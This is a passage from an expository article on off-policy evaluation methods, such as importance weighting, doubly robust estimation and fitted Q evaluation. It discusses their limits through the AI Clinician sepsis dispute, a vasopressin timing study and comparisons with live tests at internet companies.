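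$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}[w^2\sigma^2]}_{\text{random outcomes}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_x\Big(\sum_a \pi\,r^*\Big)}_{\text{differences between situations}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\mu}\big[w\,(\hat r - r^*)\big]}_{\text{errors in the model}}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the outcome for a given situation and action. Plain weighting is the special case in which the model always predicts zero. For plain weighting at the clinic, the terms are 1.70, 0 and 3.51, which add up to the variance of 5.21 found earlier. With the model that predicts 0.6 for B, the last term falls to 0.07 and the standard error for 1,000 visits drops from 0.072 to 0.042. A perfect model would lower it only to 0.041. A rough model gets nearly all the benefit because it only has to be much better than predicting zero for everyone.

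A better outcome model cannot reduce the 1.70. The sum of the first two terms is the *efficiency bound*, the lowest variance that an estimator can reach as the log grows if it must work whatever the true outcome rates are. (Always guessing 0.68 would have no variance, but would be right only in this clinic.) Wang and colleagues credit the result to a 1998 paper by Hahn. With 1,000 logged visits from the clinic, such an estimator cannot get the standard error much below 0.041, while a live run of the new policy would give 0.015.

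To reach the bound, an estimator generally needs a model whose predictions converge on the true outcomes as data accumulate. Wang and colleagues think this is unrealistic when the log records many features of each situation. Their worst-case result, described earlier, applies to such problems. In the worst case, doubly robust estimation matches plain weighting up to a constant factor, but it usually does better in practice.

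The theory above also assumes that the model is independent of the records used in the correction. A flexible model fitted to those same records can badly violate this assumption. In the extreme case, it memorises every logged outcome, so all its residuals are zero and the correction vanishes, even if it predicts new outcomes poorly.

*Cross-fitting* avoids this. The analyst splits the log in two, fits a model on each half, and uses each model to compute the doubly robust estimate on the other half. The final estimate is the average of the two, so every record contributes, but no record is evaluated with a model trained on its outcome. However, each model trains on less data. *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation without Sample Splitting using an Onsager Correction* (2026) proposes an alternative for neural networks, which trains on the whole log and then applies a mathematical correction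 to the predictions for the training records. The method assumes the propensities are known.

### Tests with known answers

To measure an estimator's error, a researcher needs the true value of the policy. The 2011 experiments by Dudík and colleagues got it from nine public data sets for classification, such as images of handwritten digits with their correct labels. The researchers trained a classifier on half of each set and treated it as the target policy, with labels as actions. On the other half they kept the result for one randomly chosen label per example and hid the rest, which turned complete data into a log. They repeated the hiding 500 times and compared the estimates of the classifier's error rate with the real one. Typical errors for five of the sets were:

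| Data set | Examples | Plain weighting | Direct method | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| glass | 214 | 0.194 | 0.147 | 0.142 |
| ecoli | 336 | 0.137 | 0.129 | 0.101 |
| vehicle | 846 | 0.062 | 0.281 | 0.058 |
| pendigits | 10,992 | 0.015 | 0.208 | 0.016 |
| letter | 20,000 | 0.049 | 0.213 | 0.030 |

The direct method used a linear model that fitted poorly, and almost all of its error was bias. It still beat plain weighting on the two smallest datasets, where noise was the larger problem. Doubly robust estimation had a smaller error than plain weighting on seven of the nine datasets, tied on one, and was marginally worse on pendigits. The paper's claim that it "uniformly improves" on earlier techniques is therefore slightly too strong.

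In a second experiment, the same researchers used data on how many visits each of about 3.9 million browsers had made to an internet portal. They hid most of these counts, with known probabilities that depended on the user's recorded features. Doubly robust estimates of the average number of visits had a typical error 13.6% lower than plain weighting. The improvement was much larger when the researchers used the estimates to train new classifiers. On one set of handwritten digits, the test error rate was 64% with plain weighting and 9% with doubly robust estimates.

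These conditions were favourable because the researchers had chosen the propensities themselves. On the search-engine log, where the recorded probabilities were only a "best effort", the doubly robust estimate was 0.974 of the true value, no better than plain weighting.

### Two wrong models

When nobody recorded the propensities, as in hospitals, both the propensities and the outcome model have to be estimated, and both will be somewhat wrong. Bang and Robins (2005) recommended doubly robust estimation for routine use because it gives the analyst "two chances" to get a nearly correct answer. Kang and Schafer (2007), in *Demystifying Double Robustness*, tested this advice on a simulated population with an average outcome of 210. Half of the outcomes were missing, and the observed half averaged 200.

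Four hidden variables determined both the outcomes and the chance of being visible. The analyst saw only distorted versions of these variables, so the natural regression models were wrong, though not obviously so. In one sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variation and its residuals looked normal. The predictions of each wrong model had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the right one. Kang and Schafer drew 1,000 samples of each size and got these results with both models wrong:

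| Method | Typical error, 200 people | Typical error, 1,000 people | Median error, 1,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome model only | 3.26 | 1.72 | 1.15 |
| Self-normalised weighting | 8.35 | 12.10 | 2.80 |
| Doubly robust | 12.96 | 157.21 | 5.32 |

With 1,000 people, the doubly robust estimate was much worse than ignoring the missing data, which would have been off by about 10. More data made the estimate worse because a larger sample is more likely to include someone whose estimated propensity is close to zero, and one such person can dominate the correction. The last row of the clinic table shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The median error, which isn't sensitive to a few disastrous samples, was still lower for the outcome model.

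In one of four comments published with the article, Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, welcomed the simple setting as a way to expose the main issues, and linked the debate to an older division between a "likelihood-oriented" school and a "weighting-based" one. Kang and Schafer acknowledge limits to their example. Their outcome model predicted well, and they note that regression loses its advantage as its predictive power falls, until it merely reproduces the average of the visible cases. Clicks are much harder to predict than their simulated outcome. They also tested only some forms of doubly robust estimator in detail. Normalising the weights, or grouping people with similar propensities, improved on the standard form, but no version they tried beat the outcome model alone.

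The most important qualification is that the doubly robust estimator did about as well as the regression when Kang and Schafer used the correct propensity model. With the outcome model still wrong and 1,000 people, its typical error was 1.75, compared with the regression's 1.72. A website that logs its own probabilities therefore has little reason to worry about this result, but a hospital that must estimate them does. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), for example, estimates propensities from clinicians' past choices and sets a floor of 0.0001, which would allow a single decision to count up to 10,000 times. Its main analysis also truncates the weights, and a second analysis omits truncation to check how much it matters.

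### Using the model only where the weights are large

If large weights cause the trouble, an analyst can use the model for those actions and weights for the rest. This is the SWITCH estimator of Wang and colleagues. For a threshold $\tau$,

$$\hat V_{\text{SWITCH}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[w_i r_i\,\mathbf{1}(w_i \le \tau) + \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_i)\,\hat r(x_i,a)\,\mathbf{1}\big(w(x_i,a) > \tau\big)\Big],$$

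where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A variant, SWITCH-DR, uses doubly robust estimation in place of plain weighting for the small weights. In the clinic, a threshold of 5 means weighting the patients on A and using the model for B, which gives 0.05 + 0.54 = 0.59. Clipping at the same value gave 0.40, because it puts nothing in place of what it removes.

Wang and colleagues choose $\tau$ by minimising the estimated variance plus the square of the largest bias the model could cause if it were wrong by the full range of outcomes on every action it handles. This rule is very cautious. In the clinic, it would use the model for B only if the log had about six visits or fewer, although a model that puts B at 0.6 is closer to the truth than plain weighting for logs of up to about 640 visits. The caution preserves the worst-case guarantee, and in tests on ten classification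 data sets, SWITCH-DR with this rule beat the other methods overall, sometimes by orders of magnitude. An analyst who knows that the model is decent could reasonably set a lower threshold.

A gentler approach keeps the doubly robust formula but shrinks the large weights in its correction. *Cross-Validated Off-Policy Evaluation* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2025) describes a version that replaces $w$ with $\lambda w/(w^2+\lambda)$. With $\lambda = 81$, B's weight of 9 becomes 4.5 and the clinic estimate averages 0.635, with half the noise. The typical error is lower than the unshrunk estimator's with 100 visits (0.08 against 0.13) but slightly higher with 1,000 (0.050 against 0.042).

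### Choosing without knowing the truth

An outcome model makes it harder to choose an estimator, because the best choice then also depends on the model's accuracy. One easy check is the size of the doubly robust correction. In the clinic it is 0.09 with a standard error of about 0.042, which suggests that the model or the propensities are wrong but doesn't show which.

There are also systematic methods, such as SLOPE, which Cief and colleagues attribute to Su, Srinath and Krishnamurthy. SLOPE orders the candidate settings from the noisiest to the most biased, then moves along the list and stops before the first setting whose confidence interval doesn't overlap with all the earlier ones. This suits a single setting such as a clipping threshold, but it is hard to apply to unrelated estimators because nobody knows which is more biased. If several policies produced the log, an analyst can instead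 treat one of them as the target, estimate its value from the others' records, and compare the estimates with its actual results. The most accurate estimator in this test may still be the wrong one for the real target policy.

Cief and colleagues adapt cross-validation, the standard way of choosing between models in machine learning. They randomly split the log, apply a candidate estimator to one part, and apply an unbiased estimator, the "validator", to the other. They score the candidate on that split by the squared difference between the two estimates. They repeat this ten times, average the scores, and choose the candidate with the lowest average after adding a margin for how much its scores vary. Noisier estimators receive a larger share of the data.

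The method was tested on nine classification data sets, where it chose between plain weighting, the direct method and doubly robust estimation. It avoided the worst candidate and on average did better than SLOPE and PAS-IF, which tended to choose the direct method even where that performed poorly. It also did well when the doubly robust validator was a poor estimator. In tests of tuning a single estimator across 90 combinations of data set and policies, rules derived from theory were generally best where they existed, and cross-validation often matched them.

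Repeated splitting can't remove the noise in the log itself. In the clinic, a validator that uses plain weighting has a standard error of at least 0.072, so it would often miss the direct method's bias of 0.09. A doubly robust validator, with a standard error of about 0.042, would detect it more often. The validator must also be unbiased, because a biased one tends to favour candidates with a similar bias, as Cief and colleagues show. When the propensities are estimated, as in most hospital data, the analyst has no validator known to be unbiased.

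It may be more useful there to estimate whether any method could give a reliable answer. Sun, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *When is Off-Policy Evaluation (Reward Modeling) Useful in Contextual Bandits?*, do this without propensities by training several outcome models and examining their predictions for the actions the target policy would take. If the models disagree, the log has too few similar cases and more data would help. If they agree that success and failure are about equally likely, more records won't help much, but recording more about each patient might. The method can also identify the groups of patients for whom an evaluation is least reliable. Its weakness is that models of the same kind can share a mistake. For example, if every model pulled drug B's success rate towards drug A's, they would all agree on the same mistaken figure of 0.59.

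## What changes when a policy makes a sequence of decisions?

A patient in intensive care gets a new treatment decision every few hours, and each decision can affect the patient's condition at the next. To judge a new policy from past records, an analyst has to estimate what would have happened if the policy had made every decision in the stay. If the doctors made the same decision as the policy would have in the morning but a different one at noon, the afternoon's records describe a condition the patient might never have reached under the policy.

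Importance weighting still works in principle. Suppose each logged sequence has $H$ decisions, and let $x_t$ stand for everything recorded before decision $t$. The weight of the sequence is the product of the weights of its decisions:

$$w_{1:H} = \prod_{t=1}^{H} \frac{\pi(a_t \mid x_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid x_t)}.$$

The estimate is still right on average if every step has overlap and no unmeasured confounding, but multiplying the weights makes them very uneven.

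Suppose each patient in the clinic example visits five times, and the clinic randomly chooses drug A or B at every visit. A patient who gets B all five times has a weight of $9^5 = 59{,}049$. In a log of a million patients, we would expect about ten such patients, and they would account for 59% of the total weight. Another 450 or so would get B four times and account for 33%. The effective sample size for the million patients is 28.

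This happens because the average squared weight is 8.1 for one decision and grows by the same factor with each further independent decision. A million sequences have an effective sample size of about 123,000 after one visit, 15,200 after two, 1,870 after three, 231 after four and 28 after five. After a sixth visit, it would be three or four.

### Shortening the product

The simplest improvement uses the fact that later decisions can't affect earlier outcomes. The outcome of the second visit needs only the weights of the first two decisions, so the analyst can give each outcome its own weight and average $\sum_t w_{1:t}\,r_t$ over the sequences. These *per-decision weights* need no further assumption and help when outcomes arrive along the way, as in the clinic. They don't help if the only outcome is whether the patient survives, because that outcome comes after the last decision and still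 needs the full product.

An outcome model can reduce the noise further. Jiang and Li (2016), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that the per-decision estimate can be computed backwards from the last step. Each step then looks like a single decision, whose outcome is the immediate result plus the estimate for everything that follows. They apply the doubly robust correction at every step:

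$$\hat V_t = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x_t)\,\hat Q(x_t,a) + w_t\big(r_t + \hat V_{t+1} - \hat Q(x_t,a_t)\big), \qquad \hat V_{H+1}=0.$$

Here $w_t$ is the weight of decision $t$ alone, and $\hat Q(x,a)$ is a model's prediction of the total outcome from that step on if the clinic takes action $a$ now and follows the target policy afterwards. The estimate is the average of $\hat V_1$ over the sequences, and it is unbiased if the propensities are exact and the analyst fits the model on separate records.

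Jiang and Li also prove a limit on what any such method can achieve. They assume nothing about which parts of a patient's history matter, so every distinct history counts as a different situation. In the version they prove, actions and observations are discrete and the outcome arrives at the end. The variance of any unbiased estimator, for one sequence, is then at least

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H+1}\mathbb{E}\Big[w_{1:t-1}^2\;\mathrm{Var}\big(V(x_t)\mid x_{t-1},a_{t-1}\big)\Big],$$

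where $V(x_t)$ is the expected outcome under the target policy given the history so far. In plain terms, chance affects how a patient responds at each step, and the estimate picks up that randomness multiplied by the square of the weight accumulated so far. The doubly robust estimator with a perfect model reaches this limit. A better model can't lower it.

The table shows how much the choice of method matters in the clinic example, where a patient averages 3.4 successes in five visits under the target policy. For each method, it gives the standard error of the estimate from a million logged patients and the number of patients the clinic would have to treat under the target policy to get an equally precise estimate.

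| Method | Standard error | Equivalent live trial |
|---|---|---|
| Whole-sequence weights | 0.68 | 2 patients |
| Whole-sequence weights, self-normalised | 0.19 | 29 patients |
| Per-decision weights | 0.18 | 33 patients |
| Doubly robust with a perfect model | 0.09 | 130 patients |
| Every visit as a separate record | 0.005 | 42,000 patients |

The last row is so much better because it uses the extra fact that, in this clinic, one visit has no effect on the next. An analyst who knows this can treat the log as five million separate decisions. Jiang and Li are wary of relying on such knowledge, since every assumption made during evaluation makes the result less credible.

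### Weights on states

Real problems usually lie between these extremes. Today's dose affects tomorrow's patient, but perhaps only through the patient's condition tomorrow. If the recorded situation contains everything from the past that matters for the future, reinforcement-learning researchers call it a *state*, and the analyst can weight states instead of whole histories. Each record gets the weight

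$$\frac{d_\pi(x)}{d_\mu(x)}\times\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\mu(a \mid x)},$$

where $d_\pi(x)$ and $d_\mu(x)$ are the shares of visits spent in state $x$ under the target policy and the logging policy.

Suppose severely ill patients make up 40% of the clinic's logged visits and would make up 20% under the new policy. A severely ill patient on B then has a weight of 0.5 × 9 = 4.5, and a mildly ill patient on B has a weight of (0.8/0.6) × 9 = 12. These weights don't grow with the number of visits.

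But the analyst has to use a model to estimate the 20% from how patients in the log moved between conditions after each drug. Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) note in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that the methods that avoid exponential growth all need substantial assumptions about the functions being fitted. The state must also be complete. If a patient's response depends on the total fluid given since admission, but the state includes only the latest dose, the weights will be wrong even with unlimited data.

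### Working backwards with a model

*Fitted Q evaluation* avoids weights by extending the direct method to sequences. The analyst starts with the last visit and fits a model that predicts its outcome from the situation and the drug. The analyst then averages the predictions over the drugs the new policy would give, which produces a value for each situation at that visit. For the visit before, the analyst fits a model that predicts that visit's outcome plus the value of the situation the patient moved to next. The analyst repeats this back to the first visit.

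Errors in the model now pass from step to step. In some problems they multiply, but in the clinic they only add up, because visits don't affect each other. The outcome model that was off by 0.09 for a single visit is off by 0.45 over five.

Wang, Foster and Kakade prove that this can happen under conditions that look very favourable. Suppose $d$ numbers describe each combination of situation and action, the true value of every policy is exactly a weighted sum of those numbers, and the log covers all $d$ numbers as evenly as possible. With a single decision, ordinary linear regression would work well, even for situations that never appear in the log. With $H$ decisions, some problems require any method to have on the order of $(d/2)^H$ records to estimate a policy's value with useful accuracy. For 20 numbers and ten decisions, that is ten billion records.

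The proof uses a small artificial problem, which for these figures has 110 situations and two actions. At each step, the log omits one special situation, whose value is $\sqrt{d/2}$ times that of the ordinary situations, or about 3.2 times here. The value of an ordinary situation depends on the special situation at the next step, so values grow by a factor of 3.2 with each step back from the end, or 100,000 over ten steps. The log gives information about the policy's value only through the rewards at the last step, which are either +1 or −1 in ordinary situations. If these rewards average exactly 0, the policy has a value of 0, but if they average 0.00001, it has a value of 1. Distinguishing these averages takes billions of records.

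This is a harsh worst case because the target policy spends all its time in situations missing from the log. It matters because a correct linear model can make up for such gaps when there is one decision, but not when there are many.

The same paper gives two conditions under which backward regression does work:

- The log must resemble what the new policy would encounter. The error bound contains one factor per step for the mismatch between the two, and the factors multiply. A factor of 1.5 at each of ten steps comes to about 58.
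- Alternatively, the model must be able to represent the quantity it predicts at every step, whatever estimate it has inherited from the step after. It isn't enough that it can represent the true values.

*Infinite-Horizon Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Chen, Scherrer and Bartlett, 2021) shows that when a problem has no final step and later outcomes count for less, the number of records needed can grow exponentially with the number of features, and in one extreme case even an infinite log is not enough.

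### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to use these methods on real patients concerns sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its organs. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels. Doctors differ widely in how much of each they give and when.

In 2018 Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues published the AI Clinician, a system that learned dosing from hospital records. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) summarise the team's claims in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*. Using two databases with 96,156 patients, the team estimated that the learned policy would lead to better survival than the doctors' decisions. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched the recommended ones. The system generally recommended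 less fluid than usual, and earlier or higher doses of vasopressors.

The system sorted each four-hour period of a patient's stay into one of 750 states and chose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The researchers evaluated it with self-normalised importance weighting.

Earlier that year, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including Komorowski, had tested this kind of evaluation in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. They took 19,275 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, one of the two databases, and learned their own policy with broadly the same states and actions. They trained it on 80% of the patients, evaluated it on the remaining 3,855, and repeated this for 50 random splits.

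On average, only 25 of the 3,855 patients had a non-zero weight. The learned policy recommended exactly one combination of doses in each state, so a single disagreement with the doctors gave a patient a weight of zero. Longer stays offered more chances to disagree, so the 25 patients stayed for only 3.7 four-hour periods on average, compared with 13 for all patients. If the policy had an independent 60% chance of agreeing with the doctors on each decision, it would agree throughout for 22% of patients with three decisions, but only 0.13% of those with 13. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched every decision for only 167 patients, whose stays averaged six periods.

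With so few patients, the estimators gave very different answers. The researchers scored survival as +100 and death as −100, but the estimators that weren't self-normalised gave values many orders of magnitude outside that range. A model-based estimate was far less noisy but far too optimistic. Later outcomes counted for less, so a policy under which every patient survived would score about 50 if stays were as long as usual. The model-based estimate for the learned policy was up to about 70, which would require every patient to survive and stays to be roughly half as long.

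A doubly robust estimator ranked the learned policy above the doctors, but it relied on that optimistic model. With self-normalised per-decision weights and no model, the apparent advantage disappeared, and a policy of never treating anyone ranked highest. This happened because of the hidden failure of overlap described earlier. Doctors almost always treat very ill patients, so those patients' records dropped out and the estimate measured only how well the healthiest patients did.

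Gottesman and colleagues also examined a simpler kind of evidence from earlier studies, which had plotted mortality against the difference between the dose a patient received and the dose the policy recommended. Mortality was lowest where the difference was zero and rose on both sides, which looked like evidence for the recommendations. But the same U shape appeared for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone. For vasopressors, the three plots were indistinguishable.

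There were two causes. Sicker patients get higher doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the dose whatever the policy recommends. The recommended doses also hardly varied on the scale of the plot. The researchers had divided doses into no treatment and four ranges, each covering the same number of patients. Because a few patients received very large doses, the typical dose in every range but the highest was close to zero on that scale. For most patients, the distance from the recommended dose was therefore nearly the same as the dose they received.

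The learned policy was also unstable. The researchers grouped patients' measurements into 100 states, learned a policy, and repeated the process with different random starting points for the grouping. The new policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices.

### The dispute over the result

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed to a similar anomaly in the AI Clinician paper. One of that paper's figures covered 500 repetitions of the analysis, and in most of them giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors' policy.

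The critics argued that the learned policy's score benefits in the same way, because it leaves out most deaths among difficult cases that the policy would have treated differently. They also built their own version of the system from 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. It scored well, but for one patient it recommended no treatment during several hours of dangerously low blood pressure.

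Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019). They agreed that the no-drug estimate counts only the healthiest patients and so can't be compared with the others, but denied that the learned policy benefits in the same way, since it gives more vasopressors than the doctors did. They also objected that the critics had used a different model, a small subset of the patients and a single hand-picked example. They added that in 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of the doctors' decisions matched the recommended action.

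The criticism of the rebuilt system is fair, because we can learn little about the original from its behaviour for one patient. The other answers are weaker. Any disagreement with the doctors reduces a patient's weight, so a policy can lose its difficult cases by recommending either more or less treatment than they gave. An action that doctors choose 5% of the time is common enough to evaluate one decision, but the stays in these data averaged more than 14 decisions, and very few doctors would follow the recommendations for that long.

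The reply included a check of the researchers' model of how patients' conditions change. When they simulated patients under the doctors' own policy, 22.47% died, compared with 22.5% in the data. The match confirms that the model reproduces the care it was fitted to, but it doesn't test the model's predictions for different care.

Both sides agreed that nobody should use the system at the bedside yet. Komorowski and colleagues described it as "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and called for prospective testing, in which researchers set the policy and then follow new patients. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues concluded in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019) that evaluation from records will be most reliable for refining existing practice, because small changes leave more patients whose care matches the new policy.

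### Tests since then

A larger study addressed a narrower question, when to add the drug vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) learned a rule from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals and evaluated it on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals. Each hour, the rule determined only whether to start vasopressin. It would have given the drug to 87% of the outside patients, compared with the 31% who received it from their doctors, and would typically have started it while the norepinephrine dose was lower.

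Self-normalised importance weighting scored the rule 31 points higher than the doctors on the study's reward scale (95% confidence interval 15 to 52). Among 628 patients held back from the original hospitals, the interval was −48 to 129, too wide to show whether the rule was better or worse.

A separate analysis compared hours when the doctors' action matched the rule with hours when it didn't. Matching was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, interval 0.73 to 0.91). This analysis is more careful than the mortality plots because the researchers adjusted for recorded differences between patients hour by hour. They also tested three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin above a fixed dose of norepinephrine, and these did worse than the doctors.

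However, the result depends on how the researchers set up the problem. It was no longer statistically significant when they used two-hour steps or when they weighted every component of the reward equally. There were also fewer matches between the rule and the doctors than the sample size suggests. Both started vasopressin for 2,362 patients, but in the same hour for only 338 (14%) of them.

Randomised trials give another reason for caution. *ABC’S of AI*, a guide for clinicians interpreting such studies, notes that the benefit was larger than expected. It cites a pooled analysis of trials in which vasopressin and similar drugs reduced the risk of death by about 5%, with an interval from a 13% reduction to a 4% increase. Those trials mostly compared giving the drug with not giving it, so they don't rule out a benefit from better timing. Natalie Achamallah, a critical-care physician quoted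 in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, said the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

A trial of the timing question is under way. According to the *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial*, 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho switch between starting vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors is low and starting it when that dose is four times as high. The main outcome is death within 28 days. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a planned completion date of July 2026 for the main results, but no findings seem to have been published by early October. The trial compares two fixed thresholds, so it doesn't test the learned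 rule, which uses several measurements and can recommend different timing for different patients.

Neither the AI Clinician nor the vasopressin rule appears to have been tested in its own randomised trial. In May 2026, Nguyen and colleagues called the lack of such trials a major barrier to using these systems. The nearest evidence on the AI Clinician's general advice comes from trials they review of less fluid and earlier vasopressors. In one trial of emergency patients with low blood pressure from sepsis, that strategy led to about the same mortality as giving more fluid. The trial gave everyone in a group the same strategy, so doses tailored to each patient might still do better.

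## How close do the estimates come to what happens when the policy is run?

Without a randomised trial of the AI Clinician, nobody can compare its estimated benefit with a real result. Most such comparisons come from internet companies, which can run a policy live for a week and also estimate its performance from old records. Jeunen notes that logs with the target policy's true value are scarce, and many belong to companies that don't release them.

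### Logs that someone randomised

Li and colleagues tested a method called replay on Yahoo's front page. One group of visitors saw an article picked uniformly at random from a pool of about 20. The analyst goes through those visits in order and keeps only the ones where the new algorithm would have shown the same article. This keeps about one visit in 20, so a log of 40 million visits leaves about two million. Averaging the results of those visits gives the same answer as self-normalised weighting, because every match has a weight of 20 and every mismatch a weight of 0.

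During the same ten days in November 2009, a separate group of visitors saw whichever article a live algorithm currently rated most likely to be clicked. Replaying that algorithm's choices on the random log gave click rates very close to the live ones, both for individual articles and for the whole site each day. To get this match, the researchers had to count consecutive views of one article as a single visit, because visitors in the live group kept seeing the same winning article, which probably made them less likely to click.

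Replay was less exact for algorithms that learned from clicks as they ran. Business rules sometimes forced an article onto the page, and the log did not record them, so offline and live click rates differed by a factor that changed from day to day. The researchers calculated the ratio of the two rates for each algorithm, then compared one algorithm's ratios with another's. A slope of 1 would mean that the rules affected both algorithms equally. Over 16 days, the slope for two simple algorithms was 1.019. Over 18 days in 2010, when one of the two was more personalised, it was 1.113. Li and colleagues conclude that replay preserves the relative performance of algorithms, but the second slope suggests that replay could favour one algorithm over another by around a tenth, which is more than many real improvements.

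*Open Bandit Dataset and Pipeline* (Saito, Matsutani and colleagues, 2020) lets anyone run this kind of test. For a week in 2019, ZOZOTOWN randomly assigned each page view to one of two policies. One picked items uniformly at random, and the other was a learning algorithm that favoured items with more clicks. An analyst can use the second policy's log to estimate the first policy's click rate, then compare the estimate with the true rate. The table gives the typical error as a share of the true rate.

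| Campaign | Records | Plain weighting | Direct method | Doubly robust with shrunken weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 10,000 | 54% | 23% | 22% |
| All items | 300,000 | 14% | 29% | 9% |
| Men's | 10,000 | 72% | 60% | 73% |
| Men's | 300,000 | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| Women's | 10,000 | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Women's | 300,000 | 16% | 17% | 12% |

In the men's campaign, the learning algorithm's click rate was 0.67% and the random policy's was 0.51%. With 10,000 records, every method's typical error was about twice that gap, so an analyst would often have ranked the two policies in the wrong order. With 300,000 records, these errors were well below the gap.

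The best method also changed with the size of the log. The direct method was the most accurate on 10,000 records in two of the three campaigns, and the shrunken estimator was the most accurate on 300,000 in all three. In the all-items campaign, the worst amount of shrinkage that Saito and colleagues tried had about four times the error of the best, and automatic tuning chose one with an error about 30% above the best. The data set has only two policies, and the analysis assumes that a click on one item doesn't depend on the items shown beside it.

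Known propensities are not enough for an accurate estimate if the policies choose among too many actions. Gilotte, Calauzènes and colleagues (2018), in *Offline A/B testing for Recommender Systems*, studied Criteo, an advertising company whose banners show several products. An action there is a whole ordered list of products, so the number of possible actions is enormous. In common ranking models, the importance weight is a product of factors, one for each slot, much as it is across a patient's visits.

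The researchers took a live test that Criteo had run and looked for a weight cap that would let an offline estimate detect a 1% improvement. No cap worked, because the noise was low enough only with a cap below 100 and the guaranteed limit on the bias was low enough only with a cap above 10²³. That limit is a worst case, which assumes that every capped list earned the maximum possible reward. The real bias was probably far smaller, but the analyst has no way to prove it.

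An outcome model doesn't help much either. The chance of a click is typically around one in a thousand, so whether a particular person clicks is almost entirely chance, and even a good prediction removes little of the noise. Gilotte and colleagues therefore modelled what the capped lists would have earned, and judged the resulting estimators by how well they correlated with business results from live tests, which is an easier standard to meet than estimating the values accurately.

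In *Offline Evaluation to Make Decisions About Playlist Recommendation Algorithms* (2019), Gruson and colleagues scored Spotify playlist recommenders on logs from users who had seen randomised recommendations. They reported that carefully conducted offline tests correlated well with live results and were likely to identify the best candidates for live testing.

*Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a ByteDance system that offers app users a few cents to watch an advertisement. The policy makes a sequence of decisions, setting the size of each offer in a limited series, usually at most 6 to 20 in about an hour. The offline score is a form of the direct method. A model fitted to the logs predicts whether the user accepts, whether they finish watching and how much the advertiser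 pays, and the score adds up the predicted profit under the new policy's offers.

The team ran four live tests with more than ten million users in each group. Afterwards it scored the same pairs of policies on logs from before each launch.

| Policy in use | Candidate | Live change in profit per user | Offline estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step policy | Sequential policy I | +7.7% | +9.0% |
| Sequential policy I | Sequential policy II | −0.9% (not significant) | −2.4% |
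| Sequential policy I | Policy trained partly on simulated users | +8.0% | +8.2% |
| Policy trained partly on simulated users | Sequential policy II, retrained | −6.6% | −8.6% |

The estimates and live results agree in direction in all four rows, but the second live test found no clear difference, so only the other three matches count as evidence. Three matches would happen by chance one time in eight. The comparison is also weaker because the team had lost the file for the original one-step policy and used an imitation built from its records. Fitted Q evaluation got the directions right too, but it estimated the third change at 3.6%, less than half the live figure.

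Zhao and colleagues also tested how reliable their score is for offers that differ from the logged ones. In the logs, each offer varied by up to 50% in either direction. When they fitted the model only to records within 20% and tested it on the rest, its error in predicting revenue rose from 30% to 99%. They recommend using the score to rank policies that stay close to the logged ones.

### Logs that nobody randomised

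All these companies had deliberately varied their actions. A well-known test from labour economics shows what can happen without such variation. In the 1970s the National Supported Work programme gave work experience to disadvantaged Americans chosen at random from those eligible. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data* (1986), Robert LaLonde replaced the programme's control group with people from national surveys and applied the standard methods of the time.

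For men, the experiment showed a gain of about $900 in annual earnings. An unadjusted comparison with one of the surveys showed a loss of about $15,600, mainly because most people in the survey had steady jobs. Adjusting for recorded differences brought the estimates closer to the experiment's result, but they varied so much with the choice of survey and model that LaLonde concluded the methods could not reliably reproduce it.

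Guido Imbens and Yiqing Xu reanalysed the data in *LaLonde (1986) after Nearly Four Decades* (2024). They found that modern methods, including doubly robust ones, largely agree with one another once the analyst keeps only participants and non-participants who resemble each other. The estimates may still be wrong. The same methods did poorly on LaLonde's data when used to estimate the programme's effect on earnings from before it began, which must be zero.

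Far richer records do not always solve the problem. Facebook's advertising trials are a good test of this, because the platform randomly prevents some users from seeing an advertisement and so can measure its true effect. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2019), Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues ignored the held-out users in 15 such trials. They used several methods to compare people who happened to see the advertisement with people who did not, as an advertiser without an experiment would have to. In half of the trials, every method's estimate of the increase in purchases was off by a factor of about three.

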